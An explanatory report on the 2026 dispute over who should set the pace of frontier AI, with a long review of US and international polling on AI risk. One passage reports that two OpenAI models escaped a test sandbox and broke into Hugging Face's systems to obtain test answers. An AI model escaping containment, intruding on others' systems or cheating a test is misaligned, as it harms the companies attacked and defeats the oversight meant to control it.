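# Public opinion on AI risk and the question of who should govern advanced AI

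## What is the dispute about who decides the pace of AI?

The dispute is over who has the right to decide how fast the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems advance. A few companies build those systems, and their leaders mostly set the pace. Since 2023 a growing number of scientists, politicians, campaigners and company employees have objected to so few people making such a large decision, though they disagree about who should make it instead. In 2026 the argument moved from open letters into politics. AI systems had broken into outside companies' computers during tests, and Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, asked the industry to slow down.

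"Frontier AI" means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, and the companies that build them. A general-purpose system uses one model for many tasks, such as writing software, summarising a contract or helping to plan an experiment. The best-known builders are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google (through Google DeepMind), Meta and Elon Musk's xAI, all American companies. Chinese developers are behind, but a Hong Kong professor interviewed in *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown* (Forlini, 2026) said the gap was shrinking. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a US non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, called for a halt to training the largest models and said that this would affect only "a very small pool of actors".

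### What "the pace" consists of

The pace of AI results from several separate decisions. The easiest to measure is how much computing power to use for training. Developers train a model by running huge amounts of text and other data through it on specialised chips, often for months, and adjusting it along the way. More computing power generally yields a more capable model, so limiting computing power also restrains capability. OpenAI wrote in early 2023 that the most advanced developers might at some point need to "agree to limit the rate of growth of compute" (computing power).

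Developers also choose when to start training a model and when to release it. In September 2026, OpenAI delayed the launch of a model called Astra to strengthen its safeguards, according to *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026). Governments can intervene most easily at release, and the US government has done so. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) described two months of that summer in which the Trump administration restricted frontier systems under few published rules. Anthropic had to suspend two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI had to delay the full rollout of another. It is therefore fair, though simplified, to say that companies set the pace.

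Outsiders also can't tell much about what a company is doing from its release dates, because developers use their models internally before selling them and never sell some of them. The internal use that most affects the pace of AI is AI research. If AI systems take over much of the design and training of their successors, each generation may build the next faster than people could, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. By June 2026, according to Nolan, Anthropic's Claude models were writing the large majority of the code added to the company's codebase. How much AI research to hand over to AI may be the most important of these decisions, and it is also the least visible to outsiders.

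In this debate, pacing means deliberately limiting how fast AI capabilities advance, without necessarily halting development. A pause is a temporary halt to developing systems above some level of capability.

### Four candidates and three questions

Company leaders are one candidate to set the pace of AI, if only because they largely set it now. Elected governments are the obvious alternative, since voters can remove them. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), the political scientist Hélène Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, argue for a less familiar option, a citizens' assembly, in which ordinary people chosen by lot to reflect the population hear evidence and deliberate. The assembly would be independent of both the companies and national governments. The remaining candidate is a group of states acting together. Its supporters fear that a country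 that slows down alone will let a rival take the lead, and some of them have in mind something like nuclear arms control, in which each side can check that the other is keeping the agreement.

The candidates overlap. States can only agree through their governments, and company leaders who offer to slow down usually want a government to hold their competitors to the same terms.

Much of the argument about the pace of AI treats three questions as one: how fast AI should advance, who should decide that, and how well they would decide. Answering one does not settle the others. A voter may think the present speed is about right and still object that a handful of executives set it. Another may want a slowdown and trust Anthropic's engineers to manage it better than Congress would. Opinion polls that cover only speed don't measure whom respondents would put in charge.

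Who should decide the pace of AI is a question of legitimacy, meaning the right to make decisions that bind others. Companies have the power to set the pace and may have the skill, but neither gives them that right. A legislature can have the right and still decide badly. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compared political institutions faced with AI to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a full day to say hello.

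Some people inside the companies accept the point about legitimacy. Jason Wolfe, an OpenAI employee quoted in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, noted that OpenAI has called for democratic processes, rather than individual labs, to decide the pace of progress. Wolfe agreed, but added that the public and policymakers cannot make such decisions without information about training, internal use and safeguards. The companies hold much of that information, so the public and policymakers, who have the strongest claim to decide, are currently among the least equipped to do so.

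### The 2023 letter and the 2025 statement

The best-known early statement of the objection is the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (22 March 2023). Its signatories called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They asked whether people should let machines fill information channels with propaganda, automate away all jobs, build nonhuman minds that might replace humanity, or risk losing control of civilisation. They wrote that "such decisions must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders."

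The signatories included the prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, the economist Daron Acemoglu, Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. At least one, Emad Mostaque of Stability AI, was running an AI company at the time. The letter had just over 1,100 signatures when Fortune (2023) covered it on 29 March and 27,565 by early May. The Future of Life Institute's running list, *FLI Open Letters*, now gives the total as 31,810.

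The signatories said tech leaders should not decide the pace of AI, but were less clear about who should. They still addressed their request for a pause to those leaders' companies. Governments were to impose a moratorium if the labs did not act quickly, and to create new regulatory authorities later. Labs and independent experts were to write the safety rules during the pause. The letter included no role for ordinary citizens.

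Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has since rejected the 2023 proposal on other grounds. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argues that slowing down made little sense then because nobody could have used the time well. It says the models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to much effect, so there was little misbehaviour to study. This is a serious reply on how fast AI should have advanced in 2023, but it does not answer the complaint about unelected leaders, which would stand even if they had chosen the right speed.

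The campaign demanded public consent more explicitly in the Statement on Superintelligence, which the same institute launched on 22 October 2025. Superintelligence is AI that would far exceed human ability at nearly all intellectual tasks, though the institute's definition requires only that a system outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. The one-sentence statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is both "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in" (Hardin, 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*).

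More than 700 people had signed by launch day, according to AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025). They were a more politically mixed group than the 2023 signatories, and included Trump ally Steve Bannon; Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser; Prince Harry; and Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff. Bengio, Russell and Wozniak signed again, and Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and AI pioneer, also signed. The Future of Life Institute has since counted 134,015 signatures. That total measures the campaign's reach but not the views of the public at large, because people who sign open letters are self-selected.

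Unlike the 2023 letter, the statement applies only to superintelligence and has no end date. Russell denied that it was a ban or moratorium "in the usual sense" and described it as a demand for adequate safety measures. That description fits the first condition, safety, better than the second, public support. Even if a system were demonstrably safe, the prohibition would still stand if the public did not want it.

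The statement does not define what would count as buy-in. A steady majority in polls, a vote in Congress, a referendum and the verdict of a citizens' assembly could all qualify, and they could easily produce different results. At the launch, Bengio said the public needs "a much stronger say" (Fortune, 2025), but he also did not specify which institution should decide.

### Why the dispute sharpened in 2026

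Until 2026 the case for slowing down rested largely on what AI systems might do in the future. In July OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped an isolated test environment, reached the internet and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They were trying to get the answers to the test they were taking. Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion days before OpenAI traced it to its own testing. OpenAI said one of the two models was an internal prototype it had never meant to release, so rules that covered only releases would not have applied to it. Other developers, including Anthropic, had similar but less severe incidents.

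On 28 July, about a week after OpenAI's disclosure, employees of the frontier companies published a petition called "Pacing the Frontier". The copy that akrolsmir (2026) saved that day in *Pacing the Frontier* had 1,134 signatures, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Of the signatories, 267 withheld their names. Willison (2026) recorded 1,324 signatures by 2 August in *Open letters about AI development*, and Landemore and Tang put the count at more than 1,300 in late September. In a rough tally that thezvi reproduced, based on staff numbers from LinkedIn, signatories made up only about 4% of employees across Anthropic, OpenAI and Google's AI operation, and nearly 10% at Anthropic alone. But they included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the text.

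Landemore and Tang describe the petition as a call for Washington to back an international slowdown, but its wording is weaker. The employees asked the US government to back joint international work on the "technical and governance tools" needed to pace automated AI development, so that a slowdown would be possible later if it proved necessary. The petition does not mention Hugging Face. Its stated concern is AI that does AI research, which Anthropic had already raised in June, so the July incident probably added urgency and signatures to an existing concern.

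The petition also made public that people who nominally control the pace of AI were asking for outside help to control it. Each company is under pressure not to slow down first. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) summarized the view among developers that no single lab can slow down alone.

The dispute escalated in September. On the 3rd, the lead sponsors of three state laws on frontier AI called the summer's incidents "a warning shot to us all" (New York State Assembly, *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*, 2026). Four days later, Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had signed the petition, publicly resigned and accused AI companies of racing towards self-improving superintelligence (Nolan, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, 2026).

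Amodei's essay followed on Saturday 12 September. It went further than the petition by calling for the slowdown to begin immediately. Amodei wanted outside evaluators inside the companies and coordination first among developers in democracies, then between states. Amodei argued that AI had played a growing part in building its successors since roughly that summer, and that a more capable group of equally misdirected systems could have turned the Hugging Face incident into a catastrophe. The essay also said that society "must have a say" and that a slower pace would leave time for public deliberation. Within hours Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that frontier AI development needed pacing. Musk replied, "Dario is right."

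President Trump disagreed with the calls for a slowdown. *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he told reporters in Doonbeg, Ireland, on 13 September that whoever wins with AI wins. *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (Duster, 2026) reports that he also spoke of "negative forces" predicting things that would not happen. The next day he posted that the only guardrail the United States needed was a strong and smart president, a claim about who should decide as well as about speed. That same day, China's foreign ministry dismissed the American debate as "fear-mongering," Forlini reported. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) describes Congress as still divided and inactive.

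Over one weekend, the heads of three frontier companies said that the pace of AI was too fast or the danger too great, and the elected head of the government they looked to for help refused to slow the pace. Critics of unelected tech leaders had mostly assumed that elected leaders would be more cautious. In November, Amodei tried again in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), this time proposing principles for legislation.

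## How worried is the public about AI, and about what?

Both campaigners and company leaders have appealed to the public in the dispute over how fast AI should be developed. In the United States, people who expect harm from AI clearly outnumber those who expect good. It is harder to tell how many people are worried, whether that number is still rising, and how much of the worry is about AI escaping human control rather than about jobs, privacy or misuse.

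### The level of concern in the United States

Survey answers can shift a lot with the wording, so a result that holds under several wordings is stronger evidence than any single figure. In *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, Roser (2026) compared five American surveys by different pollsters and found more negative than positive views of AI in all of them. Roser included only surveys that recruited people at random, leaving out opt-in polls, which anyone can join. In one opt-in poll, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth, compared with 3% when the Pew Research Center, a non-partisan polling organisation, put the same question to a randomly recruited panel.

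Pew also has the longest series on AI. It asks whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. In *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, McClain and Park (2026) reported that 52% were more concerned in late June 2026 and 9% were more excited. The margin of error was plus or minus 1.8 percentage points (Pew Research Center, 2026), which accounts for chance in who was sampled but not for any effect of the question's wording.

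Questions about AI's consequences produce lower figures. In Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), based on a February survey, 40% expected AI to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years and 16% expected a positive one. Fewer expected a negative effect on themselves (31%), and more expected a positive one (23%). The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* reports nearly the same split as Pew's question about society in a separate survey from almost the same weeks, with 42% expecting a negative effect on the United States over ten years and 17% a positive one.

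Two other pollsters asked whether AI does more harm or more good. In Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), a survey with Bentley University, 39% said more harm. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 55% said so in March, though Quinnipiac asked about people's day-to-day lives and offered no middle answer.

| Survey (all 2026) | Sample of US adults | Question | Negative | Both equally | Positive |
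|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, 17–23 February | 5,119 | Effect on society over 20 years | 40% | 31% | 16% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, 17 February–20 March | 1,330 (citizens only) | Effect on the US over 10 years | 42% | 32% | 17% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, 19–23 March | 1,397 | More harm or good in day-to-day life | 55% | Not offered | 34% |
| Gallup, 4–11 May | 3,270 | More harm or good | 39% | 52% | 9% |
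| McClain and Park, 22–28 June | 3,488 | More concerned or excited | 52% | 37% | 9% |

Much of the difference between poll results comes from whether people can choose a middle answer. Most Americans told Quinnipiac that AI does more harm than good, but when Gallup asked, most chose equal amounts of each. Polls on building AI data centres nearby show the same pattern. Quinnipiac found 65% against and 24% in favour, while Annenberg found 49% against and 30% neutral.

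People in the middle may have mixed feelings rather than be indifferent. When Quinnipiac asked about excitement and concern separately in March, 80% of Americans said they were very or somewhat concerned about AI, and 35% said they were very or somewhat excited. Because those shares total 115%, at least 15% were both. Strong opinions skew much more negative. Roser cites an Ipsos survey from October 2026 in which 17% called AI "extremely bad" for society and 2% called it "extremely good".

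### Is concern still rising?

The share of people who told Pew they were more concerned than excited about AI was 37% in 2021, 38% in 2022 and 52% in 2023, and it has stayed between 50% and 52% since. The jump came in the first full year after OpenAI released ChatGPT, also the year of the open letter calling for a pause. The 2021 figure is not fully comparable, because that year Pew asked about "artificial intelligence computer programs" and began with a short definition.

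In Gallup's polling, by contrast, the share who said AI does more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39% in 2026. Quinnipiac's figure for harm in daily life rose from 44% in April 2025 to 55% in March 2026. It was 53% in Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), dated 30 September, a drop small enough to be due to chance.

Opinion of AI clearly worsened between 2025 and 2026 in Gallup's and Quinnipiac's polls, but hardly at all in Pew's. This may be because the pollsters asked different questions. Someone who already felt uneasy about AI in 2025, and has since concluded that it will do harm, would give Pew the same answer in both years but could give the other two a different one. In Quinnipiac's polls, the share of people without an opinion also fell by seven points over the year, while the share expecting more good than harm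 fell by only four. Much of the increase in pessimism there may therefore have come from people who previously had no opinion, and less of it from optimists who changed their minds.

### Jobs, privacy and everyday harms

Job loss is the harm most Americans expect from AI. McClain and Park found that 71% thought AI would lead to fewer US jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024. Gallup found that 79% expected fewer jobs over the next ten years, up from 73% in 2025. In Quinnipiac's polling, the share expecting fewer job opportunities rose from 56% to 70% in less than a year.

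Far fewer people expect to lose out themselves. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 30% of employed Americans were concerned that AI might make their own jobs obsolete. Annenberg found 41% worried when it asked a broader question that also covered reduced hours. Tamilla Triantoro, a business professor at Quinnipiac, said people seem more willing to predict a tougher job market than to imagine being hurt by it themselves. But the two beliefs are compatible. If AI eliminated one job in ten, people who predicted fewer jobs would be right, and so would most workers who expected to keep theirs.

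As many people worry about privacy as about jobs, though privacy rarely comes up in the debate over how fast AI should be developed. In Pew's February survey, 71% thought AI would make their personal information less secure, and 3% thought it would make it more secure.

Opinion is more favourable on medicine. In an Annenberg Public Policy Center survey covering seven areas of life, 57% expected AI to have a positive effect on medical research, but only 19% expected one on the economy, 17% on mental health and 5% on relations between the United States and China. Quinnipiac found opinion on health care almost evenly split, with 45% saying more harm and 43% more good. On education, 64% said more harm and 27% more good. Many people who are pessimistic about AI in general evidently still want some of what it can do.

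### Misuse, loss of control and extinction

By September, many news reports described AI systems breaking out of tests, and Amodei had called for a slowdown. Quinnipiac then asked, "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" Among all adults, 73% were concerned (38% "very" and 35% "somewhat") and 25% were not.

In the same poll, 52% of respondents said they worried more about humans using AI to harm humanity, while 33% worried more about autonomous AI agents doing so. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, concluded that Americans were "much more worried" about misuse by humans.

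That goes slightly too far, because the question forced a choice. The 52% includes anyone who is terrified of both dangers but slightly more afraid of misuse. The 33% is also consistent with the 73%, because the survival question does not specify how AI would threaten humanity, and a respondent might have been thinking of terrorists using AI to design a virus. The results do show that when Americans must rank the two dangers, more of them choose misuse than the danger that most concerned the companies' employees. This order matters for policy because a company can reduce some misuse by restricting who may use a model, without slowing development of the next one.

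Other surveys suggest that fear of losing control is still common. In a 2025 Reuters/Ipsos poll of more than 4,400 US adults, reported by Futurism, 67% thought AI would have consequences beyond our control, but that phrase could cover anything from mass unemployment to a machine takeover. In a multi-country poll that GZERO Media (2026) covered in June, many respondents described scenarios in which AI "takes control" as a major source of anxiety.

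Any ranking of all these fears has to draw on different questions, so the percentages aren't directly comparable. The 73% who are concerned about human survival can't usefully be called a larger group than the 71% who foresee fewer jobs, because the first figure measures how people feel about something that might happen, while the second measures what they think will happen.

### Why "somewhat concerned" is not a probability

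Roser concluded from Quinnipiac's result that most Americans "believe there is a risk" that AI could threaten human survival. This is correct if "a risk" means any chance above zero, since people are rarely concerned about things they consider impossible. It does not follow that most Americans think extinction is likely, or more likely than, say, nuclear war.

Concern depends on how bad an outcome would be as well as how probable it is. A homeowner who believes the chance of a fire this year is well below 1% can still be very concerned about fire and buy insurance. Similarly, a person who puts the chance of human extinction from AI at one in a hundred could reasonably answer "very concerned". Another who puts it at one in five, but expects it two centuries from now, might answer "not so concerned". Quinnipiac's wording also makes it easy to express concern, because "could potentially" refers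 only to a possibility and the question gives no date.

Some people may also use a question about extinction to express a general dislike of AI. In September, 38% were very concerned about human survival, the same share that was very concerned about AI in general in March. This may be a coincidence, but it could also be because many respondents did not distinguish much between the two questions.

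The share of people who say they are "concerned" about AI doesn't show how likely they think extinction is, or how much their estimates vary. In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025) asked US adults for probabilities about a different possibility, that AI systems could have feelings and perceptions of their own. The median respondent put the chance that such systems already existed in 2024 at 5%, but the mean was 16% because a minority gave much higher numbers. Answers about extinction might well be just as uneven.

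### Young and old

The national share of adults more concerned than excited about AI has been stable in Pew's surveys since 2023, but it has shifted substantially within some age groups. Among adults under 30, it rose from 42% in 2023 to 55% in 2026, the first majority in that group. Among those aged 50 to 64, it fell from 59% to 47%, moving them from among the most worried age groups to the least worried. Among people over 65, it has stayed near 60%.

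Gallup found a similar rise among adults under 30. The share who said AI does more harm than good rose from 27% in 2024 to 47% in 2026. In Pew's February survey, 48% of adults under 30 expected AI to have a negative effect on society, compared with 37% of those aged 50 and over.

American generations barely differed in their overall concern about AI in Quinnipiac's March poll, with 35% of Generation Z (born 1997 to 2008) and 39% of baby boomers very concerned. The gaps were much larger on some specific questions. In Generation Z, 81% expected AI to reduce job opportunities, compared with 57% of the oldest generation. Generation Z also opposed letting the military use AI to select targets, by 69% to 24%, while the oldest generation supported it by 47% to 32%.

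### Democrats and Republicans

Democrats have overtaken Republicans in concern about AI. Tech Brew's *Republicans and Democrats agree on one thing* (2025) reports that in Pew's 2021 and 2023 surveys, Republicans were about 15 points more likely than Democrats to be more concerned than excited. By 2025 the parties were level, at 50% and 51%, and in June 2026 Democrats were ahead, 56% to 49%. The national total hardly moved after 2023, so Democrats must have grown more worried while Republicans grew less so.

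The change coincided with Trump's return to the White House. People often judge a risk partly by whether they trust whoever is in charge of it, and the parties switched positions in much the same way on whether the government can regulate AI. If trust explains the reversal, another change of president could undo it.

Most Democrats and Republicans have some concern about AI, but Democrats now feel it more intensely. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 89% of Democrats and 78% of Republicans were at least somewhat concerned. The gap was wider for strong concern, with 49% of Democrats and 28% of Republicans very concerned. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports a similar split in September, when 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. YouGov uses an opt-in panel, the kind that Roser excluded, but its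 result here agrees with a random sample.

### The public and AI researchers

The employees' petition showed that many people who build AI are worried about it, but not how typical they are of researchers in general. To compare researchers fairly with the public, Dreksler and colleagues put the same questions to both groups in May 2024, surveying 825 US adults and 582 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences.

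The public's and the researchers' forecasts for AI with subjective experience did not differ significantly, but their attitudes toward it did. Among the public, 59% agreed that such systems would be more dangerous to humanity than AI without feelings, compared with 46% of researchers. Developers should never choose to build them, according to 41% of the public and 17% of researchers. Most people in both groups, 85% of the public and 68% of researchers, wanted developers to start putting safeguards in place.

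This is further evidence that people can worry more about a technology without thinking it more likely, since the public was more cautious than researchers but did not expect the technology any sooner. But the finding concerns one unusual kind of AI, so it doesn't show how the two groups compare on job loss or extinction. Researchers' views may also have changed a good deal since 2024.

### Differences between countries

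Two large international surveys, published within a week of each other in September 2026, each covered 37 countries. Gallup's *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026) reported that optimism outweighed concern, while Pew's *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026) described pessimism about jobs and economic inequality. These findings can both be right, because Gallup's result concerned people's feelings about AI, and someone can enjoy using a chatbot while expecting it to put others out of work.

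Americans are unusually negative about AI. *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) reports that positive feelings were more common than negative ones in 34 of the 37 countries Gallup surveyed. The exceptions were the United States, Egypt and Palestine (Gault, 2026, *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway*). In the 2026 edition of Ipsos's 32-country survey, Americans were the most likely to think AI would make their country's economy worse.

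Other English-speaking countries are nearly as worried. Ipsos' *The British reserve* reports that products and services using AI make 62% of Britons nervous and excite only 29%. Across the 32 countries, an average of 50% are nervous. Ipsos' *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI* puts Canada and Australia in the same group.

Opinion in the European Union is more varied. In a YouGov survey of 17 markets, the French were the most likely to describe themselves as "concerned" about AI's growing role, at 27%, just ahead of Americans and Britons. Poles more often chose the milder "cautious" (33%). Optimism was highest in Hong Kong, also at 33%, although Hong Kong is a poor guide to mainland China.

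Americans' growing pessimism about AI was also not part of a worldwide trend, at least until 2025. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) shows that the share of people who thought AI's benefits outweighed its drawbacks grew between 2022 and 2025 in many of the 30 countries Ipsos tracked.

### Why are some countries more optimistic?

People in several Asian, African and Latin American countries tend to be more hopeful about AI than people in the West. In the poll GZERO Media covered, Nigeria had the largest net share of people who thought AI would make society better, followed by Vietnam, India and Brazil. GZERO Media linked this optimism to hopes of economic growth. People in rich countries fear losing the white-collar and entry-level jobs they already have.

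Economic hope plausibly explains some of the optimism about AI, but not all of it. People in Egypt and Palestine feel negative about AI, though both places are far from rich. Pablo Diego-Rosell, the Gallup scientist who wrote up its survey, suggested to Gault that stress from other causes might affect people's answers. Pew also found that more people worldwide expect AI to cut jobs than to add them. This is evidence against the idea that hopes of work drive the optimism, unless people expect economic growth without more jobs.

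Ipsos suggests that distrust explains American pessimism about AI. Many Americans think the economy is rigged for the rich and powerful, and they see AI as more of the same. This may be true of the United States, but it is harder to apply to the Netherlands, New Zealand and Ireland. People there usually trust their institutions a fair amount, yet Diego-Rosell listed all three among the most worried countries in Gallup's survey.

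Part of the contrast may come from how pollsters reach people. *How People Around the World View AI*, Pew Research Center's report on a 2025 survey of 25 countries, found more concern among people with less education and those who use the internet less often. Ipsos conducts its international surveys mostly online, so where many people are offline, its samples lean towards educated and connected people, who were less worried in Pew's survey. About half of Brazilians told Pew they were more concerned than excited, which placed them among the most worried publics, along with Americans and Italians. A year later, Brazil appeared near the top of GZERO Media's list of optimistic countries. Opinion may have changed, but the different questions and samples are at least as likely an explanation.

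Question wording also makes countries hard to compare. Lau and Nugroho warn in *How Gallup Developed Global Survey Questions About AI* that a question about AI may be easy to understand in one country and confusing in another, because familiarity varies so much. In YouGov's survey, Indonesians were the most likely to call themselves "cautious" (34%), which fits poorly with the idea that Asians are enthusiastic about AI, although a cautious person may still welcome the technology. People outside the West probably are more optimistic, since several pollsters have found this, but the size of the difference is uncertain, and "Asia" and "Latin America" are too broad to describe it well.

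### What moves concern?

Across the countries Gallup surveyed, people who used AI frequently trusted it more and worried about it less. Diego-Rosell told Gault that the biggest unanswered question was whether using AI builds trust or people who already trust AI are more willing to use it.

Wider use of AI does not seem to have reassured Americans. The share of adults who use chatbots rose from 33% in 2024 to 49% in early 2026, and over roughly the same period Gallup and Quinnipiac found opinion turning against AI. Adults under 50 are about twice as likely as older people to use ChatGPT, yet concern has risen fastest among those under 30. Knowing about AI seems to strengthen both concern and excitement. In Quinnipiac's March poll, half of those who felt they knew "a great deal" about AI were very concerned, compared with 31% of those who knew hardly anything. They were also far more likely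 to be excited, at 44% against 12%.

People may judge their own use of AI separately from its effect on everyone else. Pew Research Center found that 30% of adults thought chatbots helped their productivity and only 5% thought they hurt it. In the same survey, more than twice as many people were pessimistic as optimistic about AI's effect on society. *What Do People Really Think About AI*, a small study of 500 US adults by secondraven, used an AI interviewer to ask what respondents had in mind when they weighed AI's benefits against its drawbacks. Those thinking of their daily experience and those thinking of society gave nearly opposite answers. If people do judge the two separately, better chatbots could win more users without making the public less worried about AI.

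The summer of 2026 was a rough test of whether alarming news changes public opinion. Between Quinnipiac's March and September polls, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, employees petitioned the government and Amodei asked for a slowdown. The share of people who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives did not rise. But a break-in at a company's servers does not obviously affect anyone's daily life, so this question may have been poorly suited to detecting a change. YouGov described concerns as "rising quickly" in a poll of 18–21 September, a few days after Amodei's essay. News of incidents may have made the risks seem more serious without changing what people expected in their own lives.

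Expected job loss is the best candidate to explain why opinion of AI has recently worsened, since it has risen in all three American survey series. In Gallup's survey, the share expecting job loss rose fastest among young adults, from 62% to 75% in a single year, as their general view of AI worsened. People aged 50 to 64 don't fit this pattern. In Pew's surveys, the share of them expecting fewer jobs rose slightly between 2024 and 2026, from 69% to 72%, while the share more concerned than excited about AI fell by nine points. Many of them are near retirement and may expect AI to take jobs they will no longer need.

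## Does the public want AI slowed or stopped?

People can worry about AI without wanting it slowed down, so pollsters have also asked Americans directly about its speed. Most say AI is advancing too fast. Most also say companies should slow down or stop, and more choose slowing down than stopping. The size of these majorities varies a great deal with the question.

### Five polls on the speed of AI

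*Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) compared five national polls from that year. The share who said AI was moving too fast, or that companies should slow down or stop, ranged from 55% to 77%. Fox News polled in January, months before AI systems broke into Hugging Face. The other four pollsters interviewed people between mid-September and early October, just after Amodei called for a slowdown and Trump rejected it.

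| Poll (2026) | Respondents and margin | Question | Answers | "Too fast", "slow down" or "stop", by party |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac, 24–27 September | 1,202 adults, ±3.5 | "Which comes closest to your line of thinking" about what US AI companies should do? | "Stop developing powerful AI systems until their safety can be evaluated" 30%; slow down until then 47%; current pace 14%; move faster 5%; no answer 4% | Not published |
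| Economist/YouGov, 2–5 October | 1,381 registered voters, ±3.4 | "Do you think artificial intelligence (AI) is advancing too quickly or too slowly?" | Too quickly 71%; about the right pace 21%; too slowly 1%; don't know 7% | Democrats 82%, independents 74%, Republicans 59% |
| AP-NORC, 24–28 September | 2,140 adults, ±2.9 | Is US AI technology "developing too fast, not developing fast enough, or developing" at about the right pace? | Too fast 64%; about right 27%; not fast enough 8% | Democrats 76%, Republicans 54% (independents counted with the party they lean towards) |
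| Fox News, 23–26 January | 1,005 registered voters, ±3 | Is "the use of artificial intelligence" in the country "moving too quickly, too slowly, or at about the right pace"? | Too quickly 59%; about right 33%; too slowly 6%; don't know 1% | Democrats 64%, independents 60%, Republicans 54% |
| CBS News/YouGov, 16–18 September | 2,051 adults, ±2.5 | What should US companies do "with regard to the speed of A.I. research and development"? | Stop 12%; slow down 43%; keep the current pace 37%; speed up 7% | Democrats 68%, independents 58%, Republicans 41% |

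Only Quinnipiac and CBS asked what companies should do. The other three pollsters asked people to judge AI's speed. Someone can think AI is moving too fast without wanting American companies to slow down, perhaps because Chinese companies would carry on. Fox asked about the use of AI rather than its development. A parent who thinks schools are adopting chatbots too hastily would count towards Fox's 59%, even without any view on how fast Anthropic should train its next model.

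The polls' results are most alike on support for faster AI development. In every poll, at most 8% of respondents thought AI was developing too slowly or wanted it to go faster.

### Why did Quinnipiac and CBS get such different answers?

Quinnipiac and CBS polled about a week apart and offered nearly the same four choices, but 77% of Quinnipiac's respondents wanted companies to slow down or stop, compared with 55% of CBS's. Chance is very unlikely to explain this 22-point gap. The two published margins of error combine to √(3.5² + 2.5²) ≈ 4.3 percentage points, so if both pollsters had measured the same opinion in the same way, a gap larger than 4.3 points would appear only about one time in twenty.

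The shares for slowing down, 47% and 43%, are close enough that chance could explain the difference. In Quinnipiac's poll, the share for stopping was 18 points higher and the share for keeping the current pace was 23 points lower. These totals don't show whether Quinnipiac's question turned supporters of the current pace into supporters of a stop. Many people could instead have moved just one step, some from the current pace to slowing down and others from slowing down to stopping.

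The most obvious difference in wording is that Quinnipiac's options for stopping and slowing down both ended with "until their safety can be evaluated". That phrase gives people a reason to choose either option, and suggests that nobody can properly evaluate the systems' safety now. It also makes the stop temporary, while CBS offered to "stop development" without mentioning a restart.

The two pollsters also asked about different things. Quinnipiac asked about "powerful AI systems", while CBS asked about AI research and development in general, which includes work on detecting tumours or translating speech. A person could therefore choose to stop in the Quinnipiac poll and to slow down in the CBS poll without contradiction. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) carried the headline that Americans wanted to slow AI development "but not stop it". That summarises the CBS poll fairly, but it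 would fit Quinnipiac's less well, because nearly a third of respondents there chose to stop for the time being.

The two polls differed in several ways, so we can't tell how much of the 22 points came from the safety phrase. A pollster could find out by including the phrase for only a random half of respondents.

### What does the margin of error include?

Quinnipiac published a margin of error of 3.5 points for its poll of 1,202 people, which is larger than the 2.8 points expected from a purely random sample of that size. The 2.8 figure is the margin at 95% confidence when opinion is evenly divided, calculated as 1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 1,202).

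The most likely reason is weighting. Some people are harder to reach than others, so every sample contains too few of some groups. If a poll reaches too few young men, the pollster counts each one it did reach as more than one person. This corrects the balance but makes the result depend more on a few people's answers, which increases random error. Statisticians measure this loss of precision with the design effect, and the margin of error grows by a factor of its square root.

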